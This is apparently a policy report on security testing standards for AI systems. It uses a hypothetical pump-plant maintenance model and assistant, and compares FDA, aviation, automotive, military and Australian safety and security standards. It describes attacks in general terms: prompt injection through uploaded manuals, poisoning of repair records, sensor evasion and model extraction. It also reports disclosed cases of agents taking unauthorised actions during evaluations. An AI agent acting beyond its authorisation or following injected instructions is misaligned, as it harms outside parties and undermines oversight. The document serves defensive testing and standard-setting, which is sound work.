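The Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to distinguish between testing models and testing systems, because developers usually add safeguards to a model before deploying it, and the combination often behaves differently from the model alone. The Forum also said that some risks depend on how people use a system, so testers can evaluate those risks only in the finished application.

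In *Thoughts on NIST's Draft Cybersecurity Framework Profile for AI*, Stanley recommends testing a system's "seams", such as the boundary between the documents a model reads and the instructions it follows. At the plant, the testers would upload a malicious manual through the suppliers' normal website rather than paste it into the assistant. They would also change a reading on the test network and check whether a work order reached a technician in time.

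This stage also tests the people who run the system. The Chamber asked NIST to cover purple teaming, in which the red team works with the defenders, known as the blue team. The two teams can go through an attack step by step and find out why no alarm went off. But defenders who know when an attack is coming will watch more closely than usual, so the plant could first run the attack without telling the staff on duty, then bring both teams together to discuss it.

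### Securing the test environment

Security testers may give an AI agent powerful tools, feed it malicious instructions and turn off its safeguards, so a mistake in the test environment can harm outsiders. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluations, about half of which reached an outside party, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga. A security section should therefore set requirements for the test environment as well as the system under test.

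The main federal advice is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly intended for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend giving agents as little access as possible and using each test machine only once. All network traffic should go through a monitored gateway that allows connections only to listed addresses. Evaluators should assess the risks before they start, have a quick way to stop an agent, and expect it to find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

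The agencies' definition of an incident leaves a gap for security testing. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take, and the agencies count an attacker's prompt injection as an instruction. In a security test, the testers write the injection. If the hijacked assistant emailed a real supplier, the event would probably not meet the definition, even though the supplier would receive the same email as if the assistant had acted without instruction. A standard could close the gap by requiring testers to contain and report any action that reaches an outside system, whatever caused it.

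The executive at Mitiga also notes that the agencies' list of what to monitor omits the accounts and access tokens that an agent uses. The plant could give the test assistant its own credentials, which would not work on the live database, and keep a log that the assistant cannot edit.

The testers also need to protect their own files. By the end of the test, they have a copy of the weights and a list of working attacks, which would save a real attacker weeks. They may also have hundreds of poisoned models, which they should label clearly and delete afterwards in case someone installs one by mistake.

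### What can testers inspect, estimate or prove?

Inspection suits requirements about things that exist at a particular moment, such as a threat model, an access rule or a backup. For example, testers can be sure that a contractor's account could not edit old records on the day they tried it, but they can't be as sure that no contractor will ever find a way to edit them.

Testers can usually only estimate a system's resistance to attack. NIST AI 800-3, a February report covered by ExecutiveGov, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed test set from its accuracy more generally. A model's resistance to a fixed set of attacks is likewise distinct from its resistance to attacks more generally.

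A tester can prove some narrow claims mathematically. Randomized smoothing, for example, can prove that small changes to an input cannot change the answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the standard version. The software makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to the numbers in each copy, and returns the model's most common answer. A small change by an attacker makes little difference to the noisy copies as a group, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

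The answer is guaranteed to stay the same if the attacker's total change is smaller than the radius *R*:

*R* = (*σ*/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise. The most common answer has a probability of at least *p*₁, and the runner-up has a probability of at most *p*₂. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.645. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input.

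The pump system either gives a warning or does not, so *p*₂ is 1 − *p*₁ and the formula becomes *R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*₁). Suppose the model reads 100 vibration values in millimetres per second, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and at least 95% of noisy copies lead to a warning. The radius is then 0.5 × 1.645, or about 0.82 millimetres per second.

An attacker who changes only one value by less than 0.82 therefore cannot suppress the warning. But if the attacker changes all 100 values equally, the guarantee covers changes of only about 0.082 to each, because √(100 × 0.082²) = 0.82. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who replaces the whole signal with last week's recording from a healthy pump.

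More noise increases the radius but can hide the faint early signs of a worn bearing. Testing more copies also increases the radius, but slowly. If all 1,000 noisy copies lead to a warning, the testers can claim a radius of about 2.46*σ* with 99.9% confidence. If all 100,000 copies do, the radius is 3.81*σ*, so 100 times as much computing extends it by about 55%.

The original 2019 version of the method gave correct, guaranteed answers for 49% of images in a standard test with a radius of 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a second model to remove the noise before classification. Even so, a radius of 0.5 spread evenly over an image with about 150,000 colour values changes each value by about a third of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale, far less than the change a sticker on a road sign makes.

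The method is even less useful for the maintenance assistant. Some versions cover changes to a limited number of words or characters in a text, but an attacker who writes a manual can choose every word.

A different proof can bound the effect of some data poisoning. Suppose the plant divides its repair records into 101 fixed groups, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. Editing one record can affect only one model. If 80 models vote for a warning and 21 against, the contractor would have to edit records in at least 30 groups to reverse the result. But the contractor in the earlier requirement could edit 200 records, so this proof would not be enough. Each model would also learn from only about 1% of the data and might miss more breakdowns even without an attack.

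### What must a report contain?

An attack success rate of 2% is hard to interpret without knowing how the successes are spread across tasks. Suppose testers make 20 attempts on each of ten tasks and succeed four times, which is a rate of 2% per attempt. The attacker can achieve only one of the ten goals if all four successes involve the same task, but four if each involves a different task.

Stanley proposes a minimum set of evidence that includes the scope of the test, the claims, the assumed attackers, the acceptance criteria and what the test methods tend to miss. For an attack success rate, the report should state at least:

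- what counted as a success, and who or what decided
- the numbers of attempts and successes for each task
- the version of the system, its settings and the safeguards in use
- the testers' knowledge, access and skills, and the time and queries they used
- how many different attack methods they tried, and which they designed for this system
- the uncertainty in the rate
- how well the system did its normal work with the same safeguards
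- which attacks in the threat model they did not test.

Four successful attacks in 200 independent attempts is a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 5%. The interval may be wider if the testers mostly reworded the same few attacks. The assistant's performance on normal work also matters, because an assistant that refuses to read any manual will resist every injection hidden in one but fail at work that requires reading them.

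Anyone with the full report could use it to attack the plant, so the testers could give the working attacks only to the operator and show other readers the rates, the budget and the methods in general terms.

### Fixed thresholds, graded levels or disclosure

A standard could set a fixed pass mark, such as an attack success rate below 2% within 15 attempts. Buyers would find this easy to understand, and a vendor could not choose its own target. But the vendor could hire weak testers. The agent in CAISI's 2025 experiment would have looked far better against the attack that succeeded 11% of the time than against the one that succeeded 81% of the time, so the standard would also need to set a minimum testing budget and level of tester skill. The pass mark could also become outdated as attacks improve.

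Graded assurance levels would require more evidence for systems that could do more harm. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has seven such levels. At higher levels, evaluators examine the product's design more rigorously and consider more capable attackers. They judge how difficult an attack is by the time, expertise, product knowledge, access and equipment it requires. Together, these factors are close to an attack budget.

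Stanley cites Common Criteria as a precedent but doesn't want to copy it wholesale for generative AI. He suggests basic evidence for systems that mostly read information, more for those that take in untrusted web content, and the most for those that can take irreversible actions, handle sensitive data or run code. The maintenance assistant might move up a level once it gained permission to close work orders.

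A high Common Criteria level can mislead buyers because it describes how thoroughly evaluators checked the vendor's claims, and those claims might not cover the attacks a buyer cares about. For commercial products, the United States has largely replaced the levels with protection profiles, each of which sets requirements and tests for one type of product. An AI standard could use similar profiles for types such as predictive models and agents that read email.

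If the standard required only disclosure, testers would publish their methods and results and leave the decision to the buyer. This fits NIST's preference for flexible guidance and avoids setting a passing threshold that may soon be wrong. However, a plant manager may not know whether a result of 2% is good, and a vendor with a poor result could still sell its product as "tested to the standard".

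The Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to say whether the TEVV standard will cover conformity assessment, a formal decision on whether a product meets a standard. The answer affects the choice of pass mark. A developer testing its own system wants to find as many weaknesses as possible and can keep changing its methods, but a laboratory that issues certificates needs a procedure that would lead another laboratory to much the same decision.

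The best approach is probably a mixture of pass-or-fail tests and disclosure. Requirements that testers can check by inspection should be pass or fail. A system should also fail if testers find, within their budget, any attack that could injure someone and that no other protection stops. The standard should set a larger budget for more dangerous systems, so that a vendor cannot pass by paying for a two-day test. For less serious attacks, the report could disclose the success rates. The Chamber's proposed severity classification would help testers decide which findings belong in each group.

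### Retesting after changes

A test result applies to the version that the testers attacked. Stanley suggests that reports state which changes would invalidate the evidence and how the organisation would refresh it. For the pump system, these changes might include retraining, a new data source, a new type of pump, a different warning threshold or extra permissions for the assistant.

Repeating a four-week test after every retraining would be too expensive. The plant could save every attack that has worked and run them all automatically overnight before installing a new model. It could repeat the adaptive attacks once a year, and sooner after a major change. Replacing the assistant's language model should count as major even if the new one is more capable, because in the contest CAISI found no uniform relationship between capability and resistance to hijacking.

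### A test plan for the pump system

The plan below is an example, and its figures do not come from any published standard. It assumes that the plant uses the maintenance assistant and that a burst seal on one of three pumps could kill someone.

Those three pumps break down about four times a year in total, which is too few for a useful test. Even if the model warned of all four breakdowns, its true miss rate could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. The plan therefore uses 60 recorded breakdowns of similar pumps from the vendor's other customers. If the model warned of all 60, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 5%.

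| Stage | What the testers do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | They imitate a contractor who can edit 1% of repair records, an outsider on the sensor network, a competitor with a customer account and a supplier who sends malicious manuals. | The plant's manager has approved the list and the remaining risks in writing. |
| Access and budget | Four people, including a vibration engineer, work for 20 days. They have the weights, the training code and a list of defences. | They use the whole budget, unless a failure ends the test early. |
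| Test environment | They build a copy of the system with separate credentials and a monitored gateway. | Attempts to reach the live database, the pumps or an unlisted address all fail. |
| Records | They check all records for the three dangerous pumps and 300 others, compare components with the inventory, and try to edit an old record as a contractor. | They can explain every difference, and the edit fails. |
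| Known attacks | They run published attacks and every attack that worked in earlier tests. | No attack suppresses a warning for a dangerous pump or closes a work order. |
| Poisoning | They alter up to 1% of the records and retrain the model, up to 1,000 times. | The overall warning rate falls by no more than two percentage points, and the model still warns of all 60 breakdowns. |
| Evasion | They alter readings from failing pumps, first on a computer and then on a test rig. | A warning still reaches a technician 48 hours before each breakdown of a dangerous pump. |
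| Model extraction | They send queries from several customer accounts that behave alike. | Monitoring links the accounts before they have sent 1,000 queries in total. |
| Prompt injection | They hide instructions in manuals and notes, with 15 attempts on each of 50 tasks. | No order closes without a technician's approval. The report gives the rate at which the assistant drafts a wrong closure. |
| Whole system | They run the three most damaging attacks without telling the staff on duty, then review them together. | Staff notice each attack and restore a trusted version within the time the plant has set. |
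| Report and retest | They give the plant the full results and the saved attacks. | The plant runs the saved attacks after each retraining and repeats the full test every year or after a major change. |

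## How do existing safety standards pair with security standards?

If security testers find a way to suppress a pump warning, the plant's safety engineers need to know, because they may have assumed that the warning always arrives. Makers of medical devices, aircraft, cars and weapons already face this problem, and most handle safety and security in separate documents or assessments and pass certain findings between the two. Most of these arrangements predate the widespread use of AI, so they are more useful as examples of how to connect safety and security work than as lists of AI threats.

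### Medical devices

The most detailed federal precedent is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA considers cybersecurity part of a device's safety, but it still recommends that manufacturers carry out a safety risk assessment and a separate security risk assessment alongside it.

Manufacturers generally assess safety under ISO 14971, an international standard which has them estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm. The FDA says this approach doesn't work for security because nobody can calculate the likelihood of a cyber incident from historical data or modelling. It says manufacturers should instead assess exploitability, meaning how easily someone could take advantage of a weakness. The two assessments also cover different harms, since a security breach can damage a business without injuring a patient.

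Manufacturers should tell the FDA how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment. They should also check that security protections don't create safety risks, and that safety protections don't create security risks. For example, locking a ventilator's controls after five wrong passwords could keep a nurse from using them in an emergency. Two documents from an industry standards body, AAMI TIR57 and ANSI/AAMI SW96, describe how the security and safety risk processes should connect.

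The amount of security evidence depends only on the security risk. The FDA notes that a device with a high software risk may have a low cybersecurity risk because of its design, and vice versa. A simple thermometer with no connections needs little security work, but the same thermometer needs much more if it automatically controls a treatment. An AI standard could adopt this rule so that a vendor could not skip security tests just because its model was rated a low safety risk.

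The FDA also asks manufacturers how they would defend against an attack that harms many patients at once. If every bedside monitor on a network restarted together, a hospital might not have enough staff to watch all the patients. AI creates a similar risk when many customers use the same model. A poisoned update from the pump vendor could suppress warnings at all fifty of its customers' plants, so a safety assessment of one plant would underestimate the harm.

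FDA reviewers judge the evidence before most higher-risk devices go on sale, but manufacturers run or commission the tests. A report on a penetration test, in which testers try to break into the product, should state how independent and skilled the testers were and how long they worked. If an outside company did the testing, the FDA wants that company's original report, which makes it harder for the manufacturer to leave out unfavorable findings.

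### The FDA's draft on AI devices

The FDA names AI-specific threats in a different document, the draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The draft has separate sections on validation and cybersecurity, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. It is therefore the nearest federal example of the paired structure, although it is guidance on what manufacturers should submit for review, not a general test standard.

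The cybersecurity section covers seven risks:

- data poisoning
- model inversion and theft, in which attackers infer details of a model or copy it
- evasion
- data leakage
- overfitting, which means learning the quirks of the training examples too closely
- model bias
- performance drift, in which a model gets worse as its data changes.

Bias and drift can both happen without an attacker. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025) explains that the FDA is concerned that someone could cause either deliberately, for example by manipulating the training data. If a model that reads scans became less accurate over six months, the cause might be a new scanner or a poisoned dataset. The safety team would probably notice the decline first, so it would need a rule for when to call in the security team.

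The list does not include prompt injection, though a broad reading of evasion might cover it. An industry document, AAMI CR515:2025, goes further and describes 15 types of threat to medical devices that use machine learning, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*.

The FDA's document was still a draft in July 2026, and no final version appears to have come out by late November. The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority "B-list" for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is a priority for fiscal 2027, but that may not include this draft. An AI standard could borrow the draft's list of threats now, but it should not cite the draft as settled FDA policy.

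### Aircraft

Aircraft makers use separate documents for safety and security. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems, while ARP4761A describes how to assess their safety. DO-326A adds a security process for "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", roughly a cyberattack.

Safety engineers consider what would happen if each function of an aircraft failed, and they grade the result from no effect to catastrophic. On a large airliner, a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The security team uses this graded list of failures to look for attacks that could cause them. It considers how difficult each attack would be and how well the defences work, because it can't show that an attack will happen less than once in a billion hours.

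The safety engineers then review the security team's defences, because a defence can fail too. For example, a filter between the passengers' network and the aircraft's controls might block a message that the pilots need. Each team therefore depends on the other's results, and a change to the design may require both to revise their work.

DO-326A covers attacks that could affect the safety of an aircraft. Copying an airline's maintenance model without doing anything else would fall outside its scope. It also has no list of AI-specific attacks, so a company that put a learned model in an aircraft would have to add data poisoning and evasion to its own analysis.

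The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs, though it delegates much of the detailed checking to qualified employees of the manufacturers. For years, it set special security conditions for individual aircraft models. In August 2024, it proposed general security rules to replace that case-by-case approach.

### Road vehicles

The car industry also has two standards, ISO 26262 for hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity. ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain communication between the people responsible for safety and those responsible for cybersecurity, but it lets companies decide most of what those people exchange.

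Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and how well the driver could control it. A deadly malfunction that the driver can't control gets the highest rating, D, if the dangerous situation is common, but the lowest of the four ratings, A, if the situation is very rare. An attacker could wait for that rare situation, such as an icy mountain road, before disabling the brakes, so a security team that copied the A rating would underestimate the danger.

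ISO/SAE 21434 bases its scale for physical harm on the severity scale in ISO 26262, and also covers financial, operational and privacy harm to road users. It replaces the probability of an accident with the feasibility of an attack. One optional method rates feasibility by adding up points for five factors. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

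The next table applies this method to an attack that makes a car's camera misread speed limit signs. The ratings are illustrative.

| Factor | The model's weights are secret | Someone has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
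| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 21, low feasibility | 11, high feasibility |

The car is the same in both columns, but the attack is much easier after the leak. A safety team that accepted the risk when feasibility was low would have to reconsider it. An AI standard should therefore require a new safety review when attackers gain important knowledge, as well as when the developer changes the system.

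In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal rule requires them to follow either ISO standard. The European Union and Japan apply UN Regulation 155, under which a government-approved authority checks a carmaker's cybersecurity management before approving a new type of vehicle. ISO/SAE 21434 does not list AI-specific attacks, so a company would address the camera example only if someone there thought of it.

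### The military

The US military's main system safety standard is MIL-STD-882E, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines a mishap in terms of unintentional harm, so deliberate attacks are not its main subject. However, security testers can use its hazard analysis to identify which failures would be worst.

MIL-STD-882E states that engineers can't estimate the chance of a software failure from historical data, as they might for a mechanical part. It instead bases the amount of checking on how much control the software has and how much harm it could do. Software that can take a deadly action without human approval gets the most rigorous checks. This approach suits AI because nobody has to know how often a model will fail or come under attack.

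The Department of Defense (DoD), now also known as the Department of War, has separate documents for testing. DoD (2024) set the general policy for operational and live fire testing in Instruction 5000.98. Operational tests show how a system performs in realistic use, and live fire tests show how it withstands or causes damage. DoD issued two manuals on the same day as the instruction, Manual 5000.101 on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems and Manual 5000.99 on survivability and lethality.

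The two manuals form a loose pair under one policy. An AI-guided drone could need tests under both, the first for how well its AI works and the second for whether it survives attack. They differ from a safety and security pair because a weapon can perform well and survive an attack but still endanger its own crew. MIL-STD-882E would have to cover that danger.

The 2018 memo on cybersecurity testing listed on the cover of the survivability manual described two phases. Testers first worked with a programme's staff to find weaknesses, then a red team imitated a realistic attacker while the system's users tried to carry out their mission. The AI plan for the pump plant could use the same sequence, with the technicians doing their normal work during the second phase.

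Other documents cover testing during development, when problems are cheaper to fix. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) emphasises unexpected behaviour and whether people trust a system to the right degree. DoD's September guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) includes adversarial testing and assurance cases, which are structured arguments linking a claim about a system to the evidence for it. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports that a new manual, 5000.103, covers cyber testing during development for all of the department's systems. The department also has a guide to tailoring cybersecurity for AI.

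A programme manager may therefore have to combine half a dozen documents. Separate documents let specialists update their own subject without revising the others, but they make it easier to miss a requirement. An AI standard using the same approach would need an index showing which documents apply to which systems.

Under MIL-STD-882E, the more serious a risk is, the more senior the official who must accept it. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the weapons' developers, oversees operational testing and reports to the Defense Secretary and Congress. That independence is useful only if the office has enough people, and in May 2025 the Defense Secretary cut its staff by about half.

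### The Australian Government's AI standard

Australia offers a more direct precedent because its standard is about AI and puts safety and security tests together. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28* is the part of the government's AI technical standard that covers testing for safety, robustness and reliability. It has four criteria:

| Criterion | What agencies test | Status |
|---|---|---|
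| 101 | Computing performance, such as response times under heavy load | Must |
| 102 | Safety measures, using harmful inputs and deliberately introduced faults | Must |
| 103 | Reliability over long periods, in unusual cases and under extreme conditions | Must |
| 104 | Resistance to red teams that try to break security and privacy measures | Should |

The fourth criterion lists AI-specific attacks, including backdoors, evasion, reverse engineering of a model and its data, and poisoning of data, algorithms and models. It is more specific about attacks than the aviation and car standards. But an agency could meet every mandatory criterion in Statement 28 without trying any of these attacks.

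The distinction between "must" and "should" may be reasonable for an agency that uses AI to sort meeting notes. Adversarial testing takes time and skilled people, and requiring it for every system might lead to hundreds of superficial tests. But the distinction is hard to justify for a system like the pump model, where a successful attack could kill someone. A better rule would require adversarial testing above a certain level of possible harm.

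The mandatory criteria provide some protection. A tester who feeds the system harmful inputs under criterion 102 might find a simple evasion attack, and a load test under criterion 101 might show that the system is easy to overwhelm. But neither criterion requires the tester to search for the worst input or to know how the system's defences work. Statement 28 also doesn't explain how a red team's findings should affect the safety tests.

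Australian agencies have to follow the government's wider rules on protective security. The next part of the AI standard, Statement 29, deals with conformance and compliance, so it would be a natural place to connect those rules to AI testing. An agency that met the wider rules could still skip the AI-specific attacks in criterion 104, unless one of those rules required them.

### How well have the pairings worked?

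No study appears to have compared products from companies that connect safety and security with similar products from companies that don't. Such a study would be difficult because serious attacks are rare, companies often keep them secret, and the standards keep changing. The available evidence comes mostly from incidents and government audits.

In 2015, two researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet and interfered with its transmission and brakes. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The automotive safety standard, ISO 26262, had existed since 2011, but its cybersecurity counterpart, ISO/SAE 21434, was not published until 2021. The case shows that the industry needed to consider attacks on safety functions, but not whether the later pairing of the two standards works.

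A 2017 attack is closer to the pump example. Attackers installed malicious software on a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety controllers, which were meant to shut equipment down before an accident. The attack triggered a shutdown, which revealed the intruders. The controllers' fail-safe design probably prevented something worse, so safety engineering helped even though the attackers had reached the safety equipment itself.

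The most systematic evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2018, it reported that military testers had routinely found critical cyber weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development between 2012 and 2017. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment. Some officials dismissed test results as unrealistic.

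The audit covers a period before the current manuals, so it does not test them, but it suggests that finding a weakness and reporting it to another team will not be enough. For each serious finding, an AI standard should name the person who must respond and set a deadline, and testers should repeat the attack after the fix.

### What carries over to AI?

The table compares the five precedents. The entry on how the military passes information is an inference from the purposes of its documents.

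| Field | Separate or together? | What passes between them? | Who judges the evidence? | Are AI threats named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Separate assessments, reviewed together | Security risks, and side effects of protections | FDA reviewers | Yes, in a draft |
| Aircraft | Separate documents | Failures and their severity, then proposed defences | The FAA, with delegated checks | No |
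| Road vehicles | Separate standards | Severity ratings and other information that companies choose | Carmakers in the US, approval authorities in the EU and Japan | No |
| Military | Separate standards and manuals | Hazards that guide attack tests | Senior officials and an independent test office | AI has its own test manual, and a guidebook includes adversarial testing |
| Australian Government | One statement | No exchange in Statement 28 | The statement names no outside judge | Yes, but testing for them is a "should" |

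The most useful practice to copy is using the severity ratings from the safety analysis in the security analysis. Probability estimates don't carry over as well, because an attacker can choose when and where to strike.

The FDA is considering a way to rate generative AI devices that avoids much of this problem. Its August discussion paper (FDA, 2026) proposes two scales, one for how independently a device acts and one for how harmful a wrong answer could be, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). MIL-STD-882E takes a similar approach to software. The plant could use this approach to justify stricter tests for a maintenance assistant that closes orders than for one that only summarises manuals.

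However, the same paper suggests evaluating these devices somewhat like human clinicians, first with benchmarks and then under real or representative clinical conditions. That may be sensible for assessing ordinary performance, since nobody can test every possible input, but it would not measure security by itself.

A process meant mainly to protect people from injury would do too little to prevent the theft of models and private training data. An AI security section would need to require protection for both, even where the safety team sees no hazard.

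Retraining is harder to fit into the existing processes because regulators usually approve a particular design, but the plant's model changes every few months. The FDA's partial solution is the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer update an AI device without a new application for each change the plan covers, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The FDA issued the final guidance on these plans in August 2025, the National Law Review reports.

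A similar plan for the pump model could allow retraining on new repair records if the model still passed certain safety tests. But if a contractor had poisoned those records, the approved retraining would corrupt the model, so the plan would also need security checks.

These plans would help less with a system built on another company's language model. As Mondaq notes, a generative device can change when someone updates the underlying model, the prompts or the safeguards, and its maker may know little about how the model was trained. The plant might not know its assistant had changed. Its contract with the supplier would need to require notice of updates, or let the plant keep the old version until it had tested the new one.

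Patching also works differently for AI models. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary software flaw by changing a few lines of code, then confirm that the old attack no longer works. Retraining a model to resist an attack may change thousands or billions of weights, and the model might start missing a kind of breakdown it used to catch. Testers should therefore repeat the safety tests after every security fix to a model.

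Some weaknesses have no reliable fix. When a manufacturer can't fully fix a device already on the market, the FDA recommends that it consider other protections and treat any remaining known weakness as a reasonably foreseeable risk. At the plant, the safety engineers would therefore include prompt injection in their own risk assessment, even after the security team has done all it can to prevent it.

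## How should the two sections divide and share the work?

Makers of medical devices and aircraft mostly assess safety and security separately and pass certain results between the two. An AI test standard could copy that arrangement, require a single argument covering both, or accept safety evidence only after the developer has shown that the system is secure. Each option has published supporters, and a workable standard would probably borrow from all three.

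### Separate sections with a defined exchange

In *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, Johnson and Kelly (2019) argue for keeping the two processes separate and exchanging information at set moments, which they call synchronisation points. At the pump plant, one such point might come before the security tests, when the safety engineers hand over their list of failures that could injure someone. Another might come at each retraining, when the security team confirms where the new records came from.

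The two sections should be separate mainly because safety and security work differ so much. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly, 2020) compares widely used standards from both fields. Safety standards are cautious and prescriptive because a mistake can kill someone. Security standards set no universal level of acceptable risk, so each organisation weighs the risk against what it stands to gain. Safety engineers expect their argument to stay valid until the system or its use changes in a major way, while a security argument may need revision as soon as somebody finds a new vulnerability.

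The two teams can disagree about the same equipment. A second sensor on each pump reassures the safety engineers, but it gives the security team another device to protect.

Johnson and colleagues call safety and security risks incommensurable, meaning that no single standard can judge both. If the pump system scored eight out of ten for safety and four for security, the average of six would be of no use to the plant. Staffing is also a problem, as Johnson and Kelly note that security teams are often small and short of skilled people. Managers at a plant with one security specialist might not want her to spend every week in safety meetings.

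The two sections can work separately only if they exchange the right information. Johnson and colleagues consider the exchange points in existing aviation and medical standards the bare minimum, and they look for more by linking individual requirements from the two fields. Their example uses 27 software design requirements from IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard, and 21 requirements from Common Criteria. They model the links in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that uses probabilities to show how one condition affects another. The example demonstrates the method only on requirements taken from standards, so engineers working on a real system might still miss an important link.

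Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025), in *AI Security Assurance*, describe a stand-alone security process for AI that could contain a profile of the system and its risks, a defined evaluation target, and assurance levels from basic to high. They acknowledge that the framework is conceptual and that nobody has validated it in practice. Their definition of security assurance also covers ethical requirements, such as bias and transparency. A federal security section would need a narrower definition, or it would duplicate much of the work in other parts of the standard.

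### One assurance case for both

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting safety tests, penetration tests and records of the training data's origin in the same assurance case. Most of the paper's writers worked in the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The case starts from the claim that the whole system, within its defined scope, "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks" throughout its life. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence.

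Their best argument is that separate reviews can each approve a system with a dangerous flaw. In their example, penetration testers check a robot's software for familiar weaknesses but don't consider whether a slightly altered input could fool its model. A safety board finds the mechanical parts reliable but doesn't realise that a printed pattern in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously.

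A single case could also save work. Kapusta and colleagues say that separate offices may make a developer repeat tests or write several slightly different reports. Safety engineers and security specialists also use different terms, so a "hazard" in one report and a "threat" in another may lead to the same accident. In a combined case, the argument about missed breakdowns would include the contractor who can edit repair records, so both teams would see him.

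Johnson and Kelly are sceptical of unified methods that combine safety and security analysis. They reviewed several and say that none is widely used. One requires specialists from both fields to brainstorm together, which takes a lot of time and assumes that everyone present is competent. Another worked best in the early design of a car system and could not meet all the later needs on its own. Johnson and Kelly also point out that several major security patches may come out before such an analysis can be repeated.

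These criticisms apply only partly to the defence framework by Kapusta and colleagues. It lets developers choose their own methods and reuse evidence from existing processes, so the specialists could work much as they do now. But it sets no acceptable level of risk, and Kapusta and colleagues say it needs more detail before people can apply it. It also assigns no roles, so two offices could each assume that the other was writing the link between their claims.

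The framework's definition of risk is harder to defend. It comes from MIL-STD-882E and combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. Kapusta and colleagues treat attackers as an external cause of risk and include them in the same assessment. A combined case would need to replace probability with exploitability for its security claims, as the FDA does for medical devices.

### Security as a precondition

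The strongest statement in favour of putting security first is in *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), by CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The guidelines call cyber security a "necessary precondition" for the safety of AI systems, as well as for their privacy, fairness and reliability.

Every safety test relies on the assumption that people will use the same system the testers examined. If an attacker replaces the model the next day, the test result is for a model that is no longer running. Johnson and Kelly accept this part of the argument, citing a 2013 paper by Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud for the view that a safety argument deserves little confidence if nobody has considered security.

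A test standard could turn the principle into a gate, with assessors looking at safety evidence only after the system has passed the security section. CISA and NCSC tell providers to release AI systems only after a security evaluation, but their guidelines leave out safety tests and don't set such a gate. A gate would be easy to enforce and would stop vendors from using good safety results to sell an insecure product.

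If the gate is applied literally, however, no system might ever pass it. CISA and NCSC themselves refer to the "inevitability of security incidents", and contestants in the large hijacking competition succeeded against all 13 models. The gate could also delay useful work. If the plant's maintenance assistant failed its prompt injection test, the engineers would still need to know whether the pump model can recognise a worn bearing.

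The principle works better when assessors apply it to one piece of evidence at a time. A safety result would count if the people presenting it could show that nobody had tampered with the data, model or settings behind it. The plant could then use the results for the pump model while still fixing the assistant.

A federal standard could therefore have two sections, each with its own specialists and timetable, and require a short joint argument wherever a safety claim depends on security. This combination is an inference from the three approaches, and no federal document appears to set it out.

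### The joint argument for the pump system

The pump system's safety claim is that it warns of at least 95% of breakdowns 48 hours ahead. The replay of a year's readings supports this claim only if five other statements are true:

1. The repair records that trained the model were accurate.
2. The repair records for the replay year were accurate.
3. The model now running is the one that the testers examined.
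4. The live sensor readings reach the model unaltered.
5. The warning threshold and the work-order software have the same settings as in the test.

The safety team has to check for honest mistakes that could make any of the five false. The security section has to show that an attacker could not make any of them false without someone noticing. Its evidence might include hashes of the model file, signed sensor readings, a log of configuration changes and comparisons with storeroom receipts.

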